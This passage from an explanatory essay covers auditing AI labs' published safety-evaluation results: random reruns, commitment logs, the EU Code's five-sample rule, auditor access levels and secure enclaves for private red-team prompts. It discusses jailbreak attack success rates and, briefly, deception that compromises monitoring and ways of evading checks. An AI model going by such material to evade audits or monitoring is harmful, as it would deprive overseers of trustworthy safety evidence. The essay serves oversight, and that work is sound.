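The check works only if the two models tend to fail on the same prompts. If the rates were 15% and 10%, instead of 30% and 10%, the auditor would expect 21 successes in the omitted group and find about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Averaging over several models would give a better measure of difficulty. Even if the difference were clear, the lab would still have to explain it, because it may have dropped the prompts for a reason that also makes them harder, such as confusing wording.

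The auditor can also rerun a random sample of prompts from the frame on the lab's own model. If the true attack success rate is 10%, 100 prompts should give about ten successes, compared with two at the published rate of 2%. If the published rate were right, ten or more successes would occur in fewer than one in 20,000 such reruns. A rerun with an independent grader can also expose some faults that remove no items, such as retries, a lenient grader or invented results.

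The auditor needs to use the same model version and settings as the lab, since a different system prompt could change the rate even if the lab did nothing wrong. The auditor's own software can also be wrong. Li and colleagues edited benchmark questions to see whether the models' scores would change, but on two benchmarks one kind of edit never reached the text that the software scored, which would have made the models look perfectly stable. Similarly, a rerun that accidentally read the lab's stored answers would match them exactly, so the auditor should read some of the new transcripts by hand.

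### Logging every run

A complete log lets an auditor find retries and abandoned runs directly. Before each run, the software sends an outside party an entry with a serial number, the hash of the prompt, the model version and the settings. When the run ends, the software adds the result or the reason the run stopped. The auditor checks that every start has an ending and that the lab reported the runs it said it would report.

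Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 100 of 1,000 prompts, and the lab reruns those 100 and reports only the second answers. The log has 1,100 starts, and the auditor can recalculate the rate from the first answers alone. Discarded samples and unpublished evaluations would also appear in the log. Some retries are legitimate, for instance after a server crash, so the lab should state its rule for retries before the first run.

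Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, designed a protocol with similar rules for auditing results produced by AI research agents. Safety evaluations have the same problem of missing runs. In the protocol, researchers register the model, budget, stopping rule and analysis before the run. A fixed rule then keeps every start in the record, and independent parties hold ledgers that reveal any missing starts.

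Under the protocol, one missing pair of runs can make a result inconclusive. This happened in one of Ning and colleagues' own tests, where the audit was incomplete because the analysis of a control check covered only 59 of 60 planned pairs. The team collected the records for these tests themselves, so they haven't yet shown that the protocol works against someone who wants to hide a run.

A lab can get around the log by running the model without recording the run. When a company tests a model over another company's API, the provider has its own record of each request, but there is no outside record when a lab tests its own model on its own computers. The auditor would then have to account for the lab's use of computing power, which is a much larger job than checking one evaluation.

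### The five random samples in the EU Code

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) already asks for random samples. It offers developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the extra duties the European Union's AI Act places on them. The Commission's web page has the official text and lists the companies that have signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta hasn't signed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*.

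Companies that sign the *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model. Measure 7.3 requires the report to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every evaluation relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. If the Office asks for more, the company must provide "a sufficiently large number".

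Five transcripts can show the Office what a test looks like, but they are a weak check on its results. If 10% of the transcripts are worrying, five drawn at random will include none of them 59% of the time, since $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. The Office would need 29 random transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The bigger weakness is that the company draws the samples. The measure requires them to be random but doesn't specify a method, a seed or the list to draw from. A company that discarded worrying sets and redrew, up to three draws in total, would have a 93% chance of getting a clean set of five. It could also remove items from the list and then draw at random from the rest. Companies must separately provide any transcripts that materially inform the understanding of a risk, which should bring in some of the worst cases, but they decide which transcripts qualify.

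The Office's right to ask for more samples is therefore the more useful part of the rule. The Office could ask a company to number its transcripts and commit to the list, then use a public random value to choose which to request. The measure doesn't appear to rule this out. Other auditors couldn't repeat the check, because the Office receives largely unredacted reports while the public gets at most a summary.

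The Office has had enforcement powers over these developers only since 2 August 2026. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can demand documents, commission independent evaluations and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of the most advanced models. Searches found no public record of whether the Office asked for further samples, or of how any company had drawn its five.

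Staffing may limit how many transcripts the Office can read. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

### What access auditors would get

An outside auditor without legal powers depends on what the lab agrees to show. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much access auditors have and how much confidence their conclusions deserve. The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain.

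| Level | Duration and rough cost | Access that would help a sampling audit | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several model versions through an API; a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of testing logs; staff interviews; reruns of some internal evaluations | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud |
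| AAL-3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Detailed logs; all models; records of computing use | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Completely new ways of evading checks |

At AAL-1, auditors can run their own prompts on the model, but they accept most of what the lab tells them without verifying it. They could test whether a published attack success rate is plausible, though they usually couldn't check how the lab chose its prompts.

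AAL-2 is the lowest level at which Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to detect cherry-picked evaluation results. Auditors would rerun a sample of the company's evaluations and see part of its testing logs. They would still assume that the parts they saw were representative, which is reasonable only if they choose those parts at random. If the company chooses them, the auditors have the same problem as the AI Office with its five transcripts.

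Showing that a run log is complete would take AAL-3 or AAL-4, because only those levels include thorough records of computing use. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 and the two higher levels possibly during 2027, given enough investment.

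A lab can commit to its frame without giving anyone this kind of access. The hash of the whole list is one short string, so the lab could print it in a system card or add it to a disclosure form such as an audit card. The lab would have to reveal only the items an auditor later drew.

### Secrecy, leaked prompts and hazardous answers

Deeper access can expose model weights and internal tools that are valuable to competitors and thieves, and privacy law or export controls may restrict who can see some records. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from company mergers, in which a small team examines confidential files in a closed environment and takes no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest.

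Test prompts can also leak into training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. Labs and auditors therefore have the same reason to keep their prompts from each other.

Companies' promises offer some protection. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the EU Code agree not to store or analyse an outside evaluator's test runs without permission, and Anthropic says it gives evaluators access with settings that prevent storage.

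Trask and colleagues tried a technical solution using a secure enclave, a computer whose hardware encrypts its memory so that even its operator can't read it. The hardware also signs a hash of the software it is running, so both sides can check the software before they send anything in. Google DeepMind supplied its model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The private prompts, on subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, came from a reserve set that MLCommons, a benchmark developer, had never run on any model. AVERI, an auditing organisation, encrypted the prompts and graded the answers. The evaluators kept the prompts from Google, so it couldn't select them. An enclave could in principle also let an auditor run other models on a lab's secret frame to compare the kept and omitted items.

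The protection wasn't complete. AVERI accepted that some of Google's proprietary software was closed to inspection, and Google's own services helped verify the enclave. The model was also small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, not the computing cost.

Hazardous content is harder to share safely, because a record of a successful attack may contain usable instructions for a weapon. A random draw limits how much of this content the auditor sees. If attacks succeed on 10% of the 1,200 prompts, 17 random records contain fewer than two unsafe answers on average. The auditor could read the 17 records at the lab under a confidentiality agreement, and the lab wouldn't have to show anyone the rest.
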